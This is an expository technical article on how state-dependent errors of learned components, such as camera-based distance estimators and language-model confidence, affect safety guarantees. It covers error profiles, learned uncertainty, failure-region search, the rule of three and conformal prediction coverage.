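# Safety guarantees when an AI component's error depends on the state it is in

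## What it means for an error to depend on the state

An *AI component* is a learned model whose output a larger system uses, such as a neural network that estimates a vehicle's position from camera images, a diagnostic model in a hospital, or a language model that operates software for someone. These components tend to be accurate in some situations and poor in others. The safety of the larger system depends on both the size of the errors and the situations in which they occur, but a single accuracy figure does not identify those situations. Work on safety guarantees therefore starts from the *error profile*, which is the component's error as a function of the situation it is in. The mathematics comes mostly from statistics and from control theory, the branch of engineering that uses measurements to steer physical systems.

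### A vehicle in a corridor

Suppose a small vehicle must drive down a corridor without touching the walls. Its *state*, written x, is the set of variables that describe its situation, namely its position, direction and speed, and the brightness of the corridor. The *safe set* contains every state that the designers accept, which here means every state in which the vehicle is clear of both walls. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) similarly defines a lane-keeping car as unsafe once it is L/2 or more from the centre line of a lane of width L.

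The vehicle has no direct access to its state. A camera takes an image, a network turns the image into an estimate of the distance to the wall, and a *controller* (a fixed rule from estimates to steering commands) acts on that estimate. The command moves the vehicle, the next image is different, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a *closed loop*, because the component's output affects the state it meets next. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write one turn of such a loop as

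xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ),  yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ,  uₖ = h(yₖ)

where k counts time steps, f is the physics of the vehicle, u is the steering command and h is the controller. Most of what follows concerns the middle equation, y = g(x) + v. Here g(x) is the quantity wanted (the true distance to the wall), y is the network's output, and v is the error, the difference between the two.

This drastic but useful simplification leaves v in place of all the pixels and network weights. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) call the camera and network together a "virtual sensor", which a controller's designer can treat as an ordinary noisy instrument if someone can say how noisy it is. But the noise changes with x, so the error profile describes it for each state. The full profile assigns to each x a probability distribution for v, though people often work with a summary,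 such as the mean size of the error at x.

### Two estimators with the same average

Write m(x) for the mean size of the error in state x. A test set is a sample of states, and some states turn up in it more often than others; let μ(x) be the share that falls on x. The accuracy figure is then

average error = Σ μ(x) m(x)

with the sum running over all states. So the figure is the error profile averaged over the test distribution, and it depends on both.

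Suppose estimator A overestimates a vehicle's distance to a wall by 0.10 m everywhere. Estimator B overestimates it by only 0.02 m in 90% of the test states, but by 0.82 m in the 10% nearest the wall. B's average error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10 m, the same as A's. If the controller keeps the *estimated* distance at 0.30 m or more, a vehicle using A stays at least 0.20 m from the wall. A vehicle using B crashes, because it would have to be 0.52 m inside the wall before the estimate fell to 0.30 m.

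If B's error values stay the same but its high-error region moves to the middle of a wide corridor, about three metres from either wall, an error of 0.82 m there causes only an unnecessary steering correction. Beside the wall, B's error is now 0.02 m, so it leaves more clearance than A does. This simple calculation ignores how errors can build on one another around the loop.

| Estimator | Average error | Error beside the wall | Real clearance under a 0.30 m margin |
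|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| B, bad region at the wall | 0.10 m | 0.82 m | none |
| B, bad region in mid-corridor | 0.10 m | 0.02 m | 0.28 m |

Any summary statistic that pools the errors and discards the states will fail to separate the two versions of B, the one that crashes and the one that is safer than A. The root-mean-square error, which weights large errors more heavily, is higher for B (0.26 m) than for A (0.10 m), which is a reason to worry about B. But it is the same for both versions of B, and so is the largest error, 0.82 m.

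The average error also depends on where the test drives take place, even if the component stays the same. If the drives spend half their time near the wall, the first version of B has an average error of 0.42 m. If they spend 1% of their time there, its average error is 0.028 m and it looks far better than A.

Driving research has run into the same problem. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that standard detection scores penalize missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. They computed how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error in two public driving datasets, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. This suggests that most of the errors a benchmark counts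 have little to do with collisions, although the percentages depend on the thresholds they chose. They offer the method for ranking failures, not as a substitute for testing the whole loop.

An error can matter less in the most dangerous states than in states where there is still time to act. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculated how much a missed detection adds to the risk in each state for a camera system that detects other aircraft. A miss adds the most risk when there is just enough time left to get out of the way, and almost no risk when a collision is seconds away and unavoidable. Networks trained with errors weighted by this added risk had up to 37% fewer near-collisions in simulated encounters than a network trained on overall error.

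### Bias, spread and gross failure

The error can vary with the state in three ways, which call for different remedies.

*Bias* is the mean of v at a given state. If the lens distorts the edge of the image, every estimate beside the wall may come out 0.15 m too large, and averaging ten frames would reduce the scatter but leave the 0.15 m error. A designer who knows the bias and when it applies can subtract it.

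*Spread* is how far v scatters around its mean. Motion blur at high speed widens the spread without necessarily shifting the mean, and averaging over frames reduces the spread if the frames' errors are independent. An error whose spread changes with the state is called *heteroscedastic*. Classical sensor models often assume a fixed spread. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) instead uses a noise term that is a function of x, on the grounds that vision-based components do not have fixed noise. For robots that follow a leader by camera, *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) attributes the variation to viewpoint, range and image geometry.

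A *gross failure* is an output with no useful relation to the truth, such as a missed pedestrian, a phantom obstacle, or a position in the wrong corridor. The size of the error hardly matters, so the quantity to track is the probability of a gross failure in each state. Subtraction and averaging do not handle these failures reliably. The usual remedy is some form of abstention, in which the component withholds its output and a fallback takes over.

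The mean size m(x) does not distinguish between these. A mean error of 0.82 m beside the wall could come from a steady offset of 0.82 m, or from an estimator that is off by 0.02 m in nine frames out of ten and by 8.02 m in the tenth. A controller that discards outliers could tolerate the occasional large errors but not the steady offset.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built a model of driving perception that keeps all three apart. They divided the surroundings of a car into sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 m, combined each cell with four levels of occlusion, and fitted seven numbers to each combination: two for the chance of detecting an object (given whether the previous frame detected it), two for the mean error in distance and angle, three for the spread. They then ran a simulated car towards a jaywalking pedestrian 500 times with each sensor setup. Using the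 camera alone, the car came within one metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. Using lidar, a laser range scanner, it never did. The camera setup had detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar had; it put the pedestrian in the wrong place. A detection rate measures gross failures only, and here the fault was in the position error. (All this holds for one driving program, and another might cope better with bad positions.)

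The direction of an error also matters. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates failure rates for automated vehicles, groups missed objects with readings that make an object seem farther away or faster than it is, because both make a dangerous situation look safe. Phantom objects and readings that place an object too close or show it moving too slowly make a safe situation look dangerous. Corso and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that a motor holds upright. When the pendulum leans 0.2 radians and the estimate is 0.4, the motor still pushes it back. When the estimate is 0, the error is the same size, but the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling.

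### What the profile is a function of

So far the profile has been a function of the *true state*. This suits analysis because the physics and the safe set are also functions of the true state. It also works in simulation, or on a test track where a second instrument measures the true state. In operation the true state is unknown, which is why the system needs an estimator.

The alternative is to index the error by the *observation* (the image or the estimate), which is always available. But several states can lead to the same observation. In the first version of B, a vehicle 0.18 m from the wall and a vehicle 0.98 m from it both get a reading of 1.00 m. The error is a disastrous 0.82 m in the first case and only 0.02 m in the second, and the reading alone is not enough to tell the cases apart.

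*Time* is a third possibility, and it was the usual one in earlier work on bounding errors over a whole run. Bounds that vary with time work well when every run passes the same places at the same times. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) proposed bounds that vary with the state instead, in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. In later work on a small racing car with lidar, Geng and colleagues found most of the error near a corner of the track. Fast and slow runs reach that corner at different times, so time-based bounds have to allow for the larger error for longer than either run spends there.

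The last candidate is the *environment*, such as fog, rain and lighting. One can count it as part of the state, as the corridor example does, or keep it separate, as Miao and colleagues do, since the controller cannot influence the weather. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) allows for either a continuous variable such as fog density or separate error models for day and night.

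The environment can also change how much error the system tolerates. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured how confidently five detection models recognised a stop sign at each distance, under varying fog, sun angle and occlusion. They then checked whether the models' average confidence reached 0.75 while the car still had room to stop. Fog and low light degraded recognition the most. By their formula, a car at 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 m on wet. If the models first recognise the sign at 40 m, the car can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one, even though the perception error is the same.

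Whichever variables are chosen, a profile still averages over the rest. If the test set is mostly clear weather, a profile by distance alone understates the error in fog, for the same reason that a single accuracy figure understates B's error at the wall.

### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee has assumptions, a conclusion and a probability. For the corridor with estimator A, the assumptions could be that the error never exceeds 0.10 m in any state the vehicle can reach and that the controller always keeps the estimated distance at 0.30 m or more. The conclusion would then be that the true distance never falls below 0.20 m, which holds with probability one under these assumptions.

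The 0.10 m in that argument is an *error bound*, a claimed limit on the size of the error. An average error cannot replace it, because individual errors may be many times larger. Like the profile, a bound can vary with the state. A common method is to divide the state space into *regions* and give each its own bound. B would get a bound of 0.82 m in one region and 0.02 m in the rest.

Bounds that always hold are hard to obtain for a neural network, and most results hold only with a stated probability. Geng and colleagues assume that the physics f is known, that the controller is fixed, and that the starting state and errors of a new run come from the same distribution as those of a set of recorded runs. From the recorded errors they derive a bound for each region by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on past cases into a bound with a chosen probability. They then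 compute the *reachable set* for each time step, which contains all the states the vehicle could be in, given where it started and the errors that the bounds allow. They conclude that the vehicle stays inside these sets at every step, with probability at least 95% in their experiments. If none of the sets touches a wall, the vehicle avoids the walls with at least the same probability.

The 95% guarantee covers a whole run, which is 50 steps for the racing car. A separate 95% guarantee for each step would be far weaker. If the steps were independent, it would guarantee less than an 8% chance of staying within the bound for all 50. Even with the whole-run guarantee, up to one run in twenty may break the bound. Such a run may not end in a crash, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its safety.

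Some guarantees include two probabilities. One in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) states that, with confidence at least 0.96, the system is safe with probability at least 0.93. The 0.93 applies to future runs. It is calculated from data, and unrepresentative data could make it wrong up to 4% of the time, which is why the confidence is 0.96.

Other results are deterministic. Dean and colleagues prove that the error stays below a fixed limit in every state close enough to the training data, assuming the error grows no faster than a known rate as the vehicle moves away from those data. This conclusion is stronger, but its assumption is harder to check.

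All of these are theorems about a model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, call such a result an abstract guarantee and distinguish it from an operational guarantee, which is about the deployed machine. An abstract guarantee yields an operational one only if its assumptions hold in deployment. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give an example from testing. A million miles without a test driver intervening supports a low failure rate only while other drivers behave as they did during the test, and people may well drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them. In 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring, Li and colleagues counted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. The assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified, and the papers rarely stated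 any about neural networks.

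## Estimating where a component goes wrong

The error profile was given in the corridor example, but engineers usually have to estimate it from data. They tend to have the least data from dangerous states, because test drivers avoid those states. The easiest place to start is the component itself, since a network can output a spread along with each estimate.

### Training a network to output its own spread

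Suppose a network receives an image z and must estimate the distance d to the wall. It outputs an estimate d̂(z) and a standard deviation s(z). Training treats d as a draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and adjusts the network to make the recorded distances as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing the *Gaussian negative log-likelihood*, which for one image is, up to a constant,

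L = ½ log s(z)² + (d − d̂(z))² / (2 s(z)²)

The first term grows with s and the second shrinks. For an error of a given size, L is lowest when s equals that size. With an error of 0.20 m, L is −1.1 if s is 0.20 m, 0.7 if s is 2 m, and 46 if s is 0.02 m. A spread that is ten times too small therefore raises L far more than one that is ten times too large. Over many similar images, the best s is the root-mean-square error, which includes any bias that remains in the estimates.

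Nix and Weigend proposed this method in 1994, and Kendall and Gal applied it to computer vision in 2017, including estimating depth from images. By 2022 it was the de facto standard, according to *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022). The spread is a function of the image, so turning it into a profile over states requires recording the true state for each image and averaging s² over the images from each state.

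The method captures only *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is noise in the data that more data would not remove, such as the noise caused by motion blur. It misses *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would reduce, such as when the camera sees a glass wall and none appeared in the training images. This is because training fits s(z) to the scatter in the training data, and L does not constrain s where there are no data. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks from different starting points and measure how much their estimates disagree.

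A learned spread sometimes flags unfamiliar inputs, but too erratically to rely on as a warning. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict ten properties of small molecules and then gave them molecules from a different collection. An unfamiliar molecule received a larger spread than a familiar one between 40% and 97% of the time, depending on the property and the training method, where guessing would give 50%.

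### Why a learned spread can be wrong

A large network can fit its training data exactly, noise included. The errors then go to zero, L reduces to log s, and training can lower it without limit by shrinking s. In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) proved that without a penalty on complexity the loss has no finite minimum, for an idealised network that can represent any smooth function. Penalising only one of the two outputs does not fix this. When they penalised both, a fairly narrow range of settings worked. On one side of that range the network fitted noise as if it were signal and s collapsed, while on the other the estimates were nearly constant and the network attributed all the real variation to noise.

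Seitzer and colleagues found a different fault, in the estimates rather than the spread. When training adjusts d̂, the formula for L weights each error by 1/s². Suppose that early in training the errors are 0.02 m in mid-corridor and 0.40 m beside the wall, and that s matches them. Images taken beside the wall then carry 1/400 of the weight of those taken in mid-corridor, so the errors there stay large, which keeps s large and the weight small. In a simple test, they trained a network on a sine wave with very little noise. After ten million updates, it still fitted part of the wave badly and gave that part a large spread, as if the data there were noisy. Ordinary squared-error training had reached the best fit in a hundred thousand updates. On a dataset about predicting how objects move, training neglected the most important points in this way, the ones that recorded physical interactions.

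A remedy called β-NLL multiplies each image's loss by s^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing the adjustments. With β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and with β = 1 the estimates train exactly as under squared error. In experiments, β = 0.5 generally gave the best compromise.

Jordahn and colleagues did not see this problem when they trained networks on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training too soon because they monitored L on validation data instead of the accuracy of the estimates. Stopping too soon cannot be the whole explanation, because the sine-wave failure persisted through ten million updates and across several optimizers and architectures. Whether the problem occurs probably depends on the task.

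Jordahn and colleagues saw the spread collapse. For one molecular property, the average L on new data was 281, but it fell to −1.94 when they multiplied all the variances by a single constant chosen on held-out data. So the network often ranked its cases correctly by spread and had only the scale wrong. The networks trained on the two tabular datasets barely needed the correction, probably because training stopped before they had fitted their data exactly. Jordahn and colleagues' own method avoids the problem by training the network only to make its estimates, freezing it, and then using its intermediate layers to fit s on held-out cases. For one property, 200 held-out cases were enough for this method to beat the others.

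Even the rescaled spreads did not give reliable bounds. Across 13 prediction tasks, the networks that learned the estimate and spread together produced 99% intervals that contained the true value in 91% to 98% of cases. Conformal prediction, using the same held-out data, reached 99%. A learned spread is therefore a reasonable guide to where errors are larger, but a separate calibration step has to set the size of the bound.

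### Fitting a second model to measured errors

An engineer who cannot retrain the component can model its errors from outside. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, did this in simulation, where the true state is available. They placed a vehicle in a state x, ran the perception network and recorded the perceived state x̂. They then modelled the difference as

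x − x̂ = r(x̂) + w

where r is a correction for bias and w is normal noise whose standard deviation s(x̂) also varies. Both depend on the *perceived* state, which is available during operation.

They estimated r and s with *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its *kernel* sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The correlation falls to nearly zero as the inputs move apart. Given measured errors, the process predicts r at every input, with a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation grows with distance from the data, which widens the predicted spread. To find s, they first fitted a process with constant noise, then measured how far the errors deviated from its predictions in each part of the state space, and fitted a second process to those deviations. The result is an ellipsoid around each perceived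 state that should contain the true state with 95% probability.

Part of this spread comes from ambiguous readings rather than sensor noise. For example, when the first version of estimator B reads 1.00 m, the true distance is either 0.18 m or 0.98 m. If the two are equally common in the data, a normal distribution fitted to them has mean 0.58 m and standard deviation 0.40 m, and its 95% interval includes both. If only one reading in ten comes from beside the wall, at 0.18 m, the mean is 0.90 m, the standard deviation is 0.24 m, and the interval runs from 0.43 m to 1.37 m. This interval excludes the true distance of the vehicle that is about to crash, and it is correct for 90% of these readings instead of 95%. The interval therefore depends on the assumption of a normal distribution and on which states the engineers sampled.

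Sun and colleagues tested the method on two simple systems with artificial errors and on a simulated car with a neural lane detector. Controllers that treated the perceived state as the true state left the safe set in 58%, 85% and 61% of ten-second runs that started near its edge. Controllers trained to be safe for every state in the ellipsoid left it less often. They needed fewer samples when the researchers took new ones only where training had failed to find a safe command. Those samples were concentrated near the edge of the safe set, since a rough estimate is good enough in the middle. The 95% guarantee applies to a single state, and the researchers warn that a guarantee for a whole run would need more theory.

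A second model can also predict the size of the main model's error directly. DEUP trains an auxiliary network to do this and uses its prediction as a measure of uncertainty. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023) argue in *PAGER* that uncertainty alone misses some failures. One of their examples is a parabola that drops by 20 units over a short stretch. If the training data include no points from that stretch, a network can fit a smooth curve across it with little uncertainty and a large error.

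One method uses a network that takes a training case as a reference, together with the difference between that case and a new one, and estimates the answer for the new case. The estimate changes slightly with the choice of reference, and the first score measures this variation. For the second score, the new case becomes the reference and the network estimates training cases whose answers are known. Its largest error is the score. Cases that rank high on both scores go into the highest of four risk groups.

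To test this, Thiagarajan and colleagues left a gap in the training data of nine tabular benchmarks. They then counted how many cases in the two lowest risk groups had errors among the largest fifth. On data about the control of an F-16's ailerons, this miss rate was 0.9%, against 14.4% for DEUP. On one synthetic function, it was 10.9%, against 9.3% for DEUP. They report cutting the miss rate by more than half, but compared with DEUP, that holds for only four of the nine benchmarks. The groups are also relative, since a quarter of the cases always rank as highly uncertain, however small their errors are. An engineer can use the method to decide where to test next, but not how many metres of error to allow for.

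### Searching for regions without names

When the state has a few measurable variables, a search can adjust the boundaries of the regions directly, as Geng and colleagues do with a genetic algorithm. Text and images have no obvious variables of this kind, and the inputs where the component goes wrong may share a property that nobody recorded, as with hidden subgroups in medical images.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such regions in the *confidence* of language models, which is the probability a model assigns to its answer. A model is *calibrated* if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual check groups answers by confidence alone. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on two equally common kinds of question, and gets 90% of one kind right and 50% of the other. The check finds 70% correct and no fault. The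 *miscalibration field* separates the two kinds:

δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x]

Here x is the question, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f is the stated confidence. In the example, δ is +0.2 for the first kind (underconfident) and −0.2 for the second (overconfident). δ is an error profile that describes the error in the stated confidence.

A single question says little about δ, because its *residual* Y − f is dominated by chance. One has to average over similar questions, without knowing in advance which similarities matter. The algorithm learns them:

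1. Divide the questions into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For each one, record the confidence, whether the answer was right, and the language model's internal activations at the end of the prompt.
2. Use a small network φ to map those activations to a point in a 128-dimensional space.
3. Estimate the field at x by a weighted average of the training residuals rᵢ, giving more weight to nearby questions: δ̂(x) = Σ Kᵢrᵢ / Σ Kᵢ, where Kᵢ = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).
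4. Train φ to make the average of δ̂² as large as possible. If φ places overconfident and underconfident questions together, their residuals cancel and δ̂ is near zero.
5. Add a penalty wherever the weights around a question sum to less than 20. Otherwise φ could isolate every question, and δ̂ would just reproduce the chance in each answer.
6. Choose σ and the strength of the penalty so that the corrected confidence f + δ̂ has the lowest squared error on the validation questions.
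7. Mark the test questions with δ̂ below −0.05 as overconfident and those above 0.05 as underconfident.

The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one on artificial data with three clusters. The researchers then tested twelve language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, three each from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The tests used exam questions in many subjects (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro), medical exam questions (MedMCQA), and pairs of chatbot replies where the model had to predict which one a person preferred (HH-RLHF).

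For each of the 48 combinations, the paper compares the calibration error in the worse of the two regions with the error over all test questions. In 18 of them the gap was at least 0.06, or six percentage points of confidence. It was 0.13 for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, in a region with 36% of the test cases, and 0.12 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, in a region with 41%. Gemma-3-4B had almost no gaps above 0.02 on any dataset, so the pattern is common but far from universal. The paper gives 41% as the average size of the worst region in the 18 cases, but the sizes in its table average about 26%.

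The field can also be used to correct the confidences. Standard methods adjust each confidence based only on its value, and they often worsened calibration on questions that had been well calibrated. A correction based on δ̂ reduced the error in both bad regions without harming those questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not explain why a region is miscalibrated. On MMLU-Pro, the regions they found for Qwen3-8B mixed the exam subjects, so scores by subject would not have revealed them.

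### Looking for the edge of a failure region

Finding gross failures by random testing can take an enormous number of tests. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) ran about 800 million simulations of a car at an intersection over three weeks and found about 5,000 failures, or one in every 160,000 runs.

Adaptive sampling uses the results so far to choose the next test. *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (2025) treats a failure region as the set of states where some function exceeds a threshold, and concentrates its tests near the boundary of that set. If a detector works up to some distance and fails beyond it, repeatedly halving the search range finds that distance to one part in a thousand with ten tests, while an even grid would need a thousand. The advantage over a grid is smaller when results are noisy or there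 are more variables.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) applies the idea to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The state consists of the angle of approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A failure is a missed runway. Bayesian methods of this kind fit a probabilistic model, often a Gaussian process, to the results of the tests already run, and use the model's uncertainty to choose the next state to test. Because the tests take place in a simulator, they can include approaches too dangerous to fly. A separate distribution describes how often each approach occurs, with most angles close to 3 degrees. The overall failure probability is the map of failures averaged over this distribution, so the same map can be reused for an airport with steeper approaches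 by changing the distribution.

A simpler scheme can miss failures that depend on a combination of variables. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tests robots in two stages. The first spreads simulations evenly and divides the range of each variable into ten bins. The second runs 10,000 more simulations in the bins where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. But suppose the robot always fails when one variable is in its third bin and another is in its seventh, and always succeeds otherwise. Each of those bins then has a success rate of 90%, so the second stage runs no more simulations there.

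Adaptive tests over-represent failures on purpose, so the share of tests that fail is not the failure rate. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. If the tests visit a state 100 times as often as normal operation would, each failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests this method on a simulated car that follows another and must brake in time. The true failure probability was about 0.8%, with the failures concentrated in a small region near the edge of the set of starting states. The weighted estimate settled quickly, while a bound from plain random tests varied widely. But on a simulated quadrotor, the Gaussian process was inaccurate and the learned failure region left out some of the failures. An adaptive search can prove that failures exist, but not that there are none.

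### What a map costs

Showing that a region is good takes tests inside that region. Suppose the component fails there with probability p. The probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result, p ≤ 3/n, the *rule of three*. Showing that a region fails less than once in 1,000 tests takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and ten such regions take about 30,000. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, that region needs about 4,700 tests in total.

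The same arithmetic applies to error bounds. With 3,000 independent cases from a region, there is a 95% chance that the largest error among them exceeds at least 99.9% of the errors the component makes there.

The 95% confidence applies to each region separately. If the tests in the ten regions are independent, the guaranteed confidence that all ten bounds hold is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Raising it to 95% requires 99.5% confidence in each bound, which takes about 5,300 tests per region, or 53,000 in total.

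Pooling tests across all regions requires fewer tests, but it can hide a high failure rate in a rare region. If 3,000 random tests produce no failures, the *average* failure rate is below one in 1,000. A region that accounts for 1% of operation received only about 30 of those tests, however, so its failure rate could be nearly 10%. Random driving would need about 300,000 tests to put 3,000 in that region, whereas an engineer with a simulator or a test track can run all 3,000 there directly.

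The number of tests needed grows fastest with the number of variables. Five variables with ten levels each give 100,000 regions and require 300 million tests. A Gaussian process needs far fewer because it also uses each test as evidence about neighbouring states, but its bounds depend on the assumption that neighbouring states have similar errors. The tests must also be independent. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if the lighting causes an error in one frame, it probably causes errors in the rest, so the number of separate drives is closer to the true sample size.

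### Whether the map fits noise

A search over many possible regions will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a component fails in 5% of cases everywhere, and an engineer divides 2,000 tests among 100 regions of 20 tests each. One or two regions will probably show a failure rate of 20% or more, and about 36 will show no failures at all. These differences are due entirely to chance, even though a map of them looks informative. The 36 regions with no failures are the greater safety concern, because the engineer may give them a bound that is too tight.

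To avoid this problem, the engineer can draw the regions with one dataset, fix them, and set the bounds with a second. Because the second dataset had no influence on the regions, the rule of three applies to each of them, even if the partition is poor. In the example, the regions that seemed perfect would fail about 5% of the time on the second dataset. A partition that fits noise still wastes tests and produces a useless map, but it does not produce false bounds. If the engineer redraws the regions after seeing the second dataset, the bounds need a third, because the second has now influenced the regions.

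Kobalczyk and van der Schaar follow this pattern by measuring every gap on test questions that were not used to learn the field. To check whether there was any structure to find, they also shuffled the right and wrong labels in the training and validation data for six of the 48 combinations and repeated the whole search 20 times. The real gap was larger than the average shuffled gap in all six, for example 0.117 against 0.000 for Ministral-3-14B on HH-RLHF. But for Qwen3-8B on the same dataset, shuffled labels still gave a gap of 0.063, above their 0.06 threshold for a notable case. Shuffling also leaves some structure behind, because high-confidence answers look overconfident once their labels are random. A gap just over 0.06 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the real gap of 0.135 for Qwen3-8B is much stronger evidence.

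Neither safeguard helps much when a region is tiny. In one of the 18 notable cases, Gemma-3-1B on MMLU-Pro, the worst region contains only about eight test questions (0.7% of the total). Even if a component answered all eight correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there would be 31%.

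## Guarantees on average, by group and at every point

Once the regions are fixed, engineers can set the error bounds using *calibration data*, a fresh set of cases with known answers. Taking the largest of 3,000 errors, as in the previous section, gives a bound that almost no later error exceeds. Conformal prediction gives a smaller bound that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But that probability is an average over many cases, so the bound may fail far more often in the states that matter most.

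### Three kinds of coverage

Write b(x) for the error bound at x, |v| for the size of the error, and a for the failure rate that the engineer accepts, such as 0.05. *Coverage* is the probability that the bound holds. A guarantee of coverage can take three forms:

- *Marginal coverage*: P(|v| ≤ b(x)) ≥ 1 − a, averaged over all states in the proportions in which they occur.
- *Group-conditional coverage*: P(|v| ≤ b(x) | x in G) ≥ 1 − a for each group of states G on a chosen list, such as foggy states or states near a wall.
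- *Pointwise coverage*: P(|v| ≤ b(x) | x) ≥ 1 − a at almost every individual x.

Pointwise coverage implies coverage in every group, and coverage in groups that together contain all the states implies marginal coverage. The theorems apply to any input x, whether it is a physical state, an image or a patient's record.

### From past errors to a bound

*Split conformal prediction* starts with a trained network and N calibration errors, measured on data not used in training. It assumes that these errors and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the N + 1 errors is equally likely. Errors drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable.

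If there are no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1, so its rank is at most k with probability k/(N + 1). That happens exactly when the new error is smaller than the k-th smallest calibration error. The engineer therefore takes the smallest k for which k/(N + 1) is at least 1 − a:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − a)⌉,  b = the k-th smallest calibration error

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration errors and a = 0.05, k is 95, and a new error is no larger than the 95th smallest of them with probability 95/100. With fewer than 19 calibration errors, k is larger than N, and the only valid bound is infinite.

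The derivation assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution, so the bound is valid even for a poor network, though it will be large. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage is at most 1 − a + 1/(N + 1), so the bound is not needlessly loose on average.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set gives a bound that is too small. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a formula for this risk. With 999 calibration cases and a target failure rate of 5%, the formula gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 6.2%.

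### What an average guarantee permits

Suppose an estimator's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m in mid-corridor (90% of cases) and 0.40 m beside the wall (10%). Pooling all the errors gives a 95% bound of about 0.27 m. The bound almost always holds in mid-corridor, where it is more than 13 standard deviations, but it holds only half the time beside the wall. It therefore meets the 95% guarantee on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95), but almost all the failures happen beside the wall. If wall states were only 4% of cases, a bound could fail in every one of them and still meet the 95% guarantee.

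Making the bounds as small as possible can push failures into rare states. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example with two independent normal variables, x and y. The smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the cases is a disc. Since x and y are independent, a sensible interval for y would be the same at every x. But the disc gives the widest intervals at the most common values of x, and no interval when x is more than about 2.1 standard deviations from its mean.

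Vovk measured this effect in a spam filter. For a classifier, the counterpart of an error bound is a *prediction set*, a list of labels that should include the true one. The target error rate was 5%, but averaged over eight random splits of the data, the sets missed the true label for 3.64% of legitimate emails and 9.06% of spam. The error rate also varied with the number of dollar signs in a message. It was 6.7% for messages with few and 2.9% for messages with many.

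### Why pointwise coverage needs assumptions

Pointwise coverage would rule all this out. Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can provide it under four conditions, and Vovk proved a version of the same result:

1. The number of calibration cases is finite.
2. The guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of states and errors.
3. It must hold at almost every x.
4. No single x has a positive probability of occurring, as with a continuous variable such as position.

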